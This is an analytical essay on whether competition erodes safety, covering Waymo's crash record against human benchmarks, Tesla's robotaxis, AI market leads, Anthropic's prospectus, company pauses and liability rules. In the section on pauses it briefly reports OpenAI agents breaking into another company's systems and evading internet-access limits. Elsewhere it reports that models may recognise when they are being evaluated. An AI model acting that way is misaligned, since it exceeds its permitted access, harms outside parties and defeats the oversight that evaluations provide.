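Waymo started in 2009 and did not open fully driverless rides to the public until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it provided about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. This growth does not necessarily mean that Waymo succeeded because it was careful, or that its competitors failed because they were careless.

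The crashes delayed Uber and Cruise and damaged trust in them. But Uber kept its programme for more than two and a half years after the Tempe crash and gave it up during the pandemic, which had crippled its main business. General Motors, which owned Cruise, said it left because of growing competition and the cost of expansion. Argo AI had no comparable scandal, but it closed in 2022 because its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, no longer wanted to fund it. Patience may have helped Waymo win, but so did money from its parent company, Alphabet, which could afford to wait longer than most.

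The evidence is stronger for Cruise than for Uber. Cruise went from expanding nationwide to a complete halt within a month of its crash, too quickly for cost alone to explain. But the crash may have mattered less than Cruise's failure to disclose it fully. A human driver caused the first impact, and Cruise might have kept its permit if it had described the whole event immediately.

Tesla complicates the argument further because it is now one of Waymo's main competitors, even though drivers using its assistance software have had many serious crashes, some of them fatal.

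### How the crash records compare

Waymo's record is the best evidence on whether driverless cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Four comparisons with human drivers cover increasing distances driven with no one at the wheel.

| Driverless miles | Who made the comparison | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Waymo researchers | crash rates from earlier research | 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 55% fewer that police recorded |
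| 25.3 million | Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re | insurance claims by drivers in the same postal areas | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |
| 56.7 million | Waymo researchers | crash data for the same cities | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| 271.3 million | Waymo | crash data for the same cities | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

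*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first study, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the insurance study. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the 56.7-million-mile comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports the latest figures, up to the end of June 2026.

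Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, a reduction of about 82 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 percent, which accounts only for chance and assumes the benchmark is exactly right. The biggest gain was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury-causing collisions with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404.

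The insurance study is useful because an insurer has its own data and its own money at stake, but it rests on much smaller numbers. Waymo had nine property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, and two injury claims where they would have had 26. The same method gives intervals of 78 to 95 percent for the reduction in property damage claims and 72 to 99 percent for the reduction in injury claims. Compared with newer cars that have modern safety features, Waymo's reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 percent.

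The choice of benchmark matters more than these intervals suggest. Figures in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) imply about 2.1 police-reported crashes of all kinds per million miles driven in the United States. Waymo's benchmark for crashes with injuries alone is almost twice as high. That benchmark could still be right, since city streets are more dangerous per mile than motorways, many crashes never reach the police, and Waymo's researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. But each adjustment involves judgement, and Waymo's employees made most of them. Outsiders can partly check the work because Waymo (2025) publishes its data and bases its crash counts on reports it must file with the federal government.

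*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, using reports from every company that files them. The pattern is consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection crashes, but the mix doesn't measure how often crashes happen.

Waymo's rates of serious and fatal crashes remain uncertain because such crashes are rare. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. That driver would still have a 30 percent chance of having none over that distance. At the national rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, one would expect only three or four fatal crashes in all the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

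### Waymo, Tesla and the Chinese companies in late 2026

Competition is more intense now than when Cruise closed. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report that Waymo wants to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

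Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 vehicles on Texas's public register of driverless cars in late May 2026. By 17 November it had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to the same site's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The register shows how many cars a company may run, not how many carry passengers, so Tesla's lead is weak evidence that it provides more rides. But the speed of Tesla's growth suggests that Waymo's early start has not prevented rivals from competing. Riders can switch between apps in seconds, although a newcomer still needs cars, depots and permission to operate.

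Chinese self-driving car companies compete mostly outside the United States. Baidu reported in late 2025 that its Apollo Go service was providing 250,000 driverless rides a week, and Pony.ai planned to have more than 3,000 cars by the end of 2026. American restrictions on Chinese software in connected cars, which take effect with the 2027 model year, keep these companies from competing with Waymo in the United States, so they are expanding in the Middle East and Europe. China has no public crash register like the American one, so outsiders cannot compare these companies' safety with Waymo's.

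Regulators continue to investigate the American companies after their cars reach the road. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car. The agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some safety standards did not apply to it (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Neither inquiry has established a fault.

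Waymo has had problems near schools too. In December 2025 it issued a software recall for about 3,000 cars after some drove past stopped school buses. The following month, one of its cars hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries.

So far there is no sign that competition has made Waymo's driving worse. Its injury crash rate was 80 percent lower than human drivers' in the first study and 82 percent lower in the latest, even though it had added cities and more than 260 million miles. But we can't tell from the latest figures how Waymo behaves with a close rival, because they end in June 2026, before most of Tesla's growth in Texas and before Waymo's planned fivefold expansion.

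Tesla's safety is harder to judge. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on American crash data, counts eight Cybercab crashes in the first two months. Four of them involved driverless cars moving at less than 5 mph in Austin and injured nobody. We can't calculate a crash rate without the mileage for the same cars and period. Tesla reports 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor between January and October, but that distance is too short to show much, because Waymo's benchmark for human drivers implies only two or three crashes with injuries over it.

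### Why carmakers find it hard to leave the cost to others

Many victims of self-driving cars are outsiders, such as pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, so the answer to the fourth question is yes, as it was for the Volkswagens with faulty brakes. However, the harm is easier to trace to a company than it is with many other AI technologies.

When a self-driving car crashes, the time and place are known, the car's cameras record the crash, and there are often witnesses. If nobody was in the driver's seat, the company cannot blame a driver. California requires any company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, so there is money to pay victims. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes, which lets regulators, insurers and journalists compare companies. These checks work even if passengers cannot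 judge the software. With general-purpose models, it is usually harder to establish who caused a harm.

Crashes are also common enough to provide early warning. El Español reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles each quarter. At its current rate, that distance would produce roughly 34 crashes with injuries. If a hasty software update doubled the rate, the extra 34 would be visible within months. A company that cut safety to beat a rival would therefore risk being caught during the race, before it had secured any lasting gain. Early warning also helps with the sixth question, since each failure can inform the next release, as the school bus recall did.

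This discipline works on the companies that survive it, but only after someone has been hurt. It also depends on companies reporting crashes honestly. Cruise's permit was in danger once officials learned the whole story, so the company had an incentive not to disclose it. Harsher penalties for crashes give companies more reason to hide them, unless the penalty for hiding a crash is even harsher.

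### Where the cost still falls on others

Robotaxis can cause congestion as well as crashes. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. These empty cars take up road space on the way to the next customer and delay other drivers. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and added to the jams. The delay to each person was too small to be worth a lawsuit, and Waymo did not have to pay for it. Insurance will not make companies pay for these delays, but a city could charge them for empty miles or blocked streets.

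Driver-assistance systems leave a larger gap. They steer and brake while the driver remains responsible for watching the road, so after a crash the maker can argue that the driver should have intervened. The blame can then fall on the person alone, as in Tempe, where the operator was convicted of a crime and the company that had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking was not charged. Courts sometimes divide the blame. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had taken his eyes off the road, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. But the verdict came six years after the crash, and several generations of software can reach the road in that time.

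Crash counts are less useful here as well. Most reports about driver assistance concern Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the number of Teslas in use than to a higher risk per mile. Without knowing how many miles were driven with each system on, nobody can tell which maker's product is most dangerous. The same car can also move between categories. Soha reports that the other four Cybercab crashes involved test cars with steering wheels and supervising drivers, in states that had not authorised Tesla's robotaxis. One hit another vehicle at 53 mph in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four as confidential business information.

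State rules also differ in what companies must disclose. California publishes monthly rides and empty miles, which let Hubbard measure the traffic Waymo creates. The Texas register lists vehicles but not rides or miles, so nobody can tell from it whether a company's crash rate is rising as its fleet grows. A company with a poor record has a reason to expand in states that require less disclosure, much as Uber once moved its cars to a state that didn't require a permit. Stricter states can protect their own roads, but only a federal rule would bind every competitor. The European Union already has a blunt rule of this kind, which, according to Soha, lets a manufacturer register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of any one model a year.

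## Frontier AI companies: what being first is worth and whether safety is given up for it

An AI company can offer a better model to customers in much of the world on the day of release, and a rival can answer with a better one a few weeks later. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compete in this way for the same programmers and businesses. By contrast, a robotaxi company needs cars, depots and permits before it can take passengers from a rival in a new city.

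### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests of AI models into one index of capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of those leads were probably too small for customers to notice. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so the public ranking can differ from the real one. Even so, these leads are much shorter than the two years Remington Rand had before IBM arrived.

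According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025), OpenAI's share of the business market fell from half in 2023 to 25 percent in 2025, behind Anthropic with 32 percent and just ahead of Google with 20 percent. The site credits Anthropic's gains to two Claude models that attracted programmers and other business customers. These market shares match a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution. The same survey found that only 11 percent of businesses had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Because the market was growing so fast, a newcomer could overtake OpenAI by winning most of the new spending, without persuading many existing customers to leave.

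Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 147 percent to 45 percent in 2026. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). In thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a spell of weaker models. He writes that customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra can't explain much of the slowdown, because OpenAI released it only in September. Understanding AI raises another possibility, that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. If Mowshowitz is right, a few months with weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth a great deal, but its revenue still rose by $5.2 billion in the third quarter.

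The companies act as if any lead could easily be lost. Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and three years later, in December 2025, OpenAI did the same after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed GPT-5 on important tests. *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, and temporarily moved staff to ChatGPT. Unlike the drug companies Cockburn and Henderson studied, OpenAI reassigned people as soon as a competitor overtook it. The answer to the third question, whether rivals are close and really racing, is therefore yes. But the episode is not evidence that OpenAI cut safety work, because Altman reportedly put off new products.

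### What a new model earns

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus for investors has some of the best public evidence of what a new model is worth. More than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

This does not mean that Anthropic would lose four-fifths of its income if it released nothing for six months. Customers move to the newest Claude because it is better, and many would have kept paying for the old one if there had been no replacement. However, they would have compared it with whatever OpenAI and Google had released in the meantime.

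Contracts do little to keep customers from leaving Anthropic. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay according to use, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) explains. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many of these customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its largest customers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, whereas Muppidi and Hirsch report that five provided about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, an investment research site, customers outside the top five provided 79 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

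So far, Anthropic customers who were free to leave have bought more instead. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) cites a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who cut back or left. This growth suggests that customers value the product, but it gives little indication of whether they would stay if a rival had a better one.

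Prices have fallen quickly. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the investment analysts Morningstar that processing text with AI costs 97 percent less than at the end of 2024. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled 13 percent of text traffic in April and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customer spending there. The most likely explanation is that developers gave simple work to cheap models and kept paying for the best ones where quality mattered.

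If so, the prize is the premium customers pay for the best model, which appears to be large. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44 percent in the second quarter. A company could not charge so far above those costs for long if customers thought rival models were just as good.

Being first is therefore worth a lot, but each gain is brief, so the answer to the first question is only partly yes. Brief gains are enough to sustain a race, as they were for the high-speed traders, because another prize soon follows and a company that sits out loses real money. This market is more like the perpetual race Askell and colleagues describe than a contest with a finish line.

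### Could one company pull away?

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), a study of the market for large language models, describes fierce competition today and forces that could leave the market to a few companies, or even one. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but a company can then sell that model to millions of customers. The company with the most customers can spread the cost over more sales and charge less, or spend more on the next model.

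User data might strengthen this effect, since the maker of a popular assistant has more conversations to learn from, but the advantage seems limited so far. By 2025 people were sending OpenAI more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to The Tech Portal, yet Anthropic overtook it among businesses. Everyday conversations may help little with programming, where a company learns more from checking whether code runs.

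Switching costs could also protect a leader. A bank that has built its software around one model, tested it and had its lawyers approve it would have to repeat much of that work to use another. Menlo's 11 percent is consistent with this. The traffic on Vercel isn't, perhaps because Vercel is designed for developers who can change models with little effort. If so, switching costs would be significant for banks and hospitals but small for start-ups. They may shrink as AI systems get better at rewriting the software that ties a customer to a supplier.

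The strongest barrier today is computing power. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which Yeni Şafak equates to nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch count up to $807 billion when they include conditional contracts. Few newcomers could match this spending, so it satisfies one of Lieberman's conditions for a lasting lead, the early capture of scarce resources. But it protects the leading companies as a group and gives none of them an obvious advantage over the others. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but is also one of its shareholders and suppliers.

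These commitments also make slowing down more expensive. Anthropic must pay for much of the computing power even if it doesn't have customers for it, and Understanding AI estimates that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recover the cost. A company in this position has a strong reason to keep releasing better models, even if being first brings no lasting advantage.

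### Documented changes and guesses about motive

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days, rather than the months they once had, to check new models for dangerous abilities. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing, and linked the change to pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both sides accepted that testing had become shorter, but they disagreed about whether it had become worse. The time spent can't settle that, since a good automated test may find in an hour what took a person a week. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and outside experts need time to find those.

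Days later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards a dangerous model must have. A new clause let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause is a documented response to rivalry, but it only permits an adjustment and does not show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard.

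Anthropic has also dropped commitments, though not always with competitors in mind. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, because the model might help novices build biological weapons, but it had not defined the fourth level as fully as it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* revealed the change. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision, and the company later added that its current policy did state which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the policy still lacked the promised tests for early signs of those capabilities. Anthropic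 clearly fell short of its original promise, but nothing in the exchange shows that competition was the cause.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Semafor, a news site, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The role of rivalry is explicit in this case, because the company made its rivals' position a condition of pausing.

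Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. An article in Tech Trenches suggests that the motive was money, and notes that investors valued Anthropic at only about $4 billion when it made the promise. A richer company has more to lose from a pause, but that doesn't show that money drove the decision, because the argument about careless rivals would apply to a poor company too. That argument is itself open to question, because in Grace's spreadsheet model a player facing a committed racer could still do better by working only on safety, provided that enough of the work reached the rival. Whether a pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe depends partly on whether other companies would use the safety research it did during the pause.

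Both companies have now said, in effect, that how careful they are depends on how careful their competitors are. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this kind of dependence can support restraint, because each firm rewards the other for slowing down. But the provisions of 2025 and 2026 only set out when a company may be less careful, and include no promise to be more careful when a rival is. This makes it easier for a race to the bottom to begin, but does not prove that one has begun.

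Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, as Yeni Şafak reports. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company expects some of the industry may not adopt such measures. Shareholders can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers include almost everything, which makes it weak evidence for any particular risk. Anthropic also told investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy systems, according to Dagens PS. Both statements can be true if reliability attracts customers but some precautions, such as months of extra testing, don't. What the companies gave up in 2026 is better evidence of whether safety slows them down.

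### What the pauses cost

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. In August, after its agents broke into another company's systems, it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. It also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, Dagens PS reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*.

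The August pause did not visibly hurt OpenAI's business. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI. But lost training time would affect sales only once a later model came out late or weaker, so that quarter's results can't show how much the pause hurt the business.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about a week before the news about Astra. Mowshowitz judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to stay ahead until OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Anthropic therefore benefited from the gap, though it had not rushed out a product to exploit it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold Astra back, since businesses do not want an agent they can't trust with their systems, and another incident might have cost OpenAI more than a missed launch.

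These pauses came after things had gone wrong, so they show that OpenAI would give up time once it had seen a danger, but not that it would do so on suspicion. Google provides an earlier example of a delay for testing alone. According to *AI Roundup 147*, it held back Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety evaluations before releasing it in December 2025, the month of OpenAI's code red. Google was doing well at the time, which fits the prediction of *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader can take more safety precautions than a company trying to catch up.

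Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer precautionary delay on 30 November 2026, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the company had planned to start pre-training its next flagship in November but would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

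Anthropic used the delay to strengthen its defences against theft and to improve the model's alignment with human values. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The second group is only about 2 percent of its 5,300 employees, but it includes some of its senior technical leaders. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Smaller research projects continued, however, and the company had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier.

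Anthropic's sales allow a rough estimate of the delay's cost. Suppose that revenue would otherwise keep growing by 45 percent a quarter, that all this growth depends on new models, and that a six-week delay in training makes every later model six weeks late. Revenue would then be about 16 percent lower than without the delay, a loss of about $2.7 billion in a quarter the size of the third quarter of 2026. The true loss could be much smaller, because research continued and existing models still sell. It could be larger if customers left for a better model that a rival released in the meantime. Anthropic can afford a loss of this size because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its founders can also accept the loss without other shareholders' support, because they kept 50.1 percent of the votes after the share sale.

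Money may matter less to Anthropic than its place in the race. The six-week postponement is almost as long as the median leader stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. Amodei called it substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese companies are generally six to twelve months behind. It will be hard to tell whether rivals have taken advantage of the postponement until the models they trained during it reach customers.

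### Was the restraint also good business?

Critics had reason to doubt Anthropic's sincerity. On 12 September, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes the model as an attempt to keep pace with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic replied that the call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research, not present ones. This position is consistent, but it let the company argue for restraint without holding back any product it was ready to sell.

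The prospectus supported the same conclusion. Mowshowitz inferred from it that Anthropic would admit independent evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also accused the company of playing down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The delay in November went further than his reading suggests, because it did not depend on rivals doing the same.

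A company about to sell shares has an interest in seeming both powerful and responsible. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by warnings from Anthropic's own researchers but told the BBC that some of this might be marketing, as Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching the stock market. If the warnings were marketing, they had a financial cost. Dagens PS reports that AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's September essay, when Anthropic was trying to attract investors.

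The timing of the November announcement fits both readings. It came 11 days after Anthropic went public and raised $81.3 billion, so buyers had already paid for their shares. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay in training a powerful model over security concerns in its October prospectus, according to The Indian Express. If that was the same delay, investors knew about it when they bought.

A more serious charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which a leading company shapes an industry's rules to protect itself. The charge gained force in October 2026 with the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill's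 language on whether federal rules would override state laws.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that companies assess the risks of each new model before training it or using it internally, and that government agencies or licensed auditors test it. Evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do. The proposed law would also limit how far AI may improve itself without human involvement, and would stop companies from training or using models above a given capability without adequate safeguards. A regulator would set the thresholds and could ban models that were too dangerous. States could add stricter rules, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits.

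Different rules would favour different companies. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company more in proportion to its income, which would help Anthropic against newcomers. But Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to help build the next one. This would restrict the leader first, and Anthropic was arguably the leader when he proposed it. Anthropic also asked to stay exposed to stricter state laws and to lawsuits, which a company that cared only about its own protection would not do.

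The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture for another reason. He argues that companies usually win favourable rules slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people are already wary of the industry. His argument is more reassuring about a law's broad aims than about its details. A regulator would later decide which capabilities count as dangerous and which tests are good enough, and the companies would know more about both than anyone else involved.

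OpenAI answered Amodei within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to prove it could control the risks at one level before moving to the next, starting by showing that people can see and understand what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman wanted the whole industry to accept common safety guidelines, because otherwise a careful company would lose to careless ones. They did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

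They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently. This is a serious weakness, because without a shared measure no company can be sure that the others are keeping to the limit.

Amodei and Altman both say they want a rule for everyone, and each of their companies has also accepted some delay on its own. Neither company has promised to stop if others continue. They resemble Schelling's hockey players, who favored a helmet rule but would not wear helmets unless others did, except that a player without a helmet mostly endangered himself.

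### Testing against the clock

AI capabilities have outpaced the institutions meant to check them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recalls that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. METR, a research organisation, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Recent estimates suggest that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate it would grow nearly threefold during a six-month test like the one GPT-4 received, so the tested model would be well out of date by the time its developer released it.

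A company could test several models at once, but extra weeks of testing may not add much certainty. METR has said that it cannot reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours with its current tests, so it needs better ones. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which severely limits its ability to judge their safety. Extra time helps more if researchers use it to design better tests than if they only rerun the old ones. On the sixth question, capabilities do advance faster than testing, and a pause alone would not change that.

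A company can delay alone at little risk if the delay is short compared with the usual lead. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new model for research that advances capabilities. That is less than a third of the seven weeks that the median leader stays ahead, so Anthropic risks little by doing this before its rivals do. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which is longer than the median lead. A company that waited that long alone could expect a rival to overtake it before the wait ended, which is a good reason to ask for a common rule.

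Both waiting periods are meant for a time when AI does much of the work of AI research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to reach that point, which the company calls "closing the loop", and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The possibility of AI doing this research is also the strongest argument that a lead could become permanent. Sales figures can't test that argument because they come from years when people did most of the research.

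Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company is two months ahead and capability doubles every four months. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI-led research cut the doubling time to one month for both companies, the same two-month lead would make the leader's systems four times as capable. The rival would still reach each level two months later, but by then the leader could have used its advantage to win customers, buy computing power or do things that the rival could not yet do. A six-week pause would also mean giving up a 2.6-fold improvement in capability, compared with about 1.3-fold at the slower rate.

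The example assumes that both companies speed up equally and learn nothing from each other. If the leader gets better AI researchers first and keeps them to itself, the gap in months could grow as well. If its ideas leak, or rivals learn how its systems work by using them, the gap could close. AI-led research might also be held back by a shortage of computing power or by experiments that take a fixed time, in which case progress would speed up much less.

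The isolated computing clusters that Anthropic has built to stop thieves from copying its models also protect its research methods from competitors. This secrecy makes a lead last longer, which increases the gain from being first. Rivals also find it harder to check whether the company is keeping to any pause it has promised. But a stolen model could end up with someone who would not pause at all. Evaluators working inside the company could ease the conflict between keeping secrets and letting rivals check, because they could report how the company was behaving without revealing how its models work.

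## Frontier AI companies: who pays when their systems do harm

Anthropic bears the cost of delaying a model, but if a model harms someone who never bought it, the victim bears the cost unless a court, an insurer or a regulator shifts it to the company. Making companies pay for all the harm their models do would keep some useful products off the market.

### How much of the harm should a company bear?

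A company doesn't collect all the benefit of what it sells. Customers keep part of it, called consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay. A company that had to pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit would be too cautious. Choi and colleagues work out the right balance for a company without competitors. Its decisions about when to release a product match society's if

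harm others bear ÷ harm the company bears = consumer surplus ÷ profit.

If a safe product earns the company a profit of 10 in each period and gives customers a surplus of 40, the company receives one fifth of the total benefit, so it should bear one fifth of any harm.

To see what happens at other shares, suppose that an unsafe product does 1,000 of harm before the company withdraws it. The company can release it now or test it for one period first. The test catches 80 percent of unsafe products and never fails a safe one, and both periods count equally. The model then gives these limits on the chance that the product is unsafe:

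| Share of the harm the company pays for | Releases at once if the chance is below | Never releases if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| One fiftieth | 38% | 71% |
| One fifth | 5.9% | 20% |
| All of it | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Between the two limits, the company tests the product first and releases it if it passes. If the chance is 10 percent, society would want the same. A company that pays for only one fiftieth of the harm would release the product at once, and one that pays for all of it would never release the product, even after a successful test.

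The right share may be much smaller than one fifth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. By the rule above, a company that kept 2.2 percent of the value should bear 2.2 percent of the harm. So even though AI companies pay for only a small part of the harm they cause, they may not be paying too little.

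But Nordhaus's figure is an average across the American economy and may be a poor guide to a close race. If a rival will release an equally good model seven weeks later, customers lose only seven weeks of benefit when the first company waits. The first company's decision to release therefore adds much less benefit than the model's total value, which is a reason to make the company bear more of the harm.

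The rule also doesn't account for how carefully a company builds its product. A company that pays for one fifth of the harm would not spend $1 on a safeguard that prevents $3 of damage, because it would save only 60 cents. Choi and colleagues leave safety spending out of their model and call adding it a natural next step. Full liability would make the company buy the safeguard, but it could also delay a useful product. A government could avoid this trade-off by requiring certain safeguards, or by making companies pay for all the harm while rewarding them for benefits they can't charge for.

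When two companies compete, the right level of liability aligns their joint interests with society's, but each may still release too early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues would therefore also reduce the first-mover advantage or regulate releases directly. They cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who point out that a regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risk, so a simple charge for expected harm does not produce the best outcome. Guerreiro and colleagues propose separate rules for experiments and for public release.

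### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

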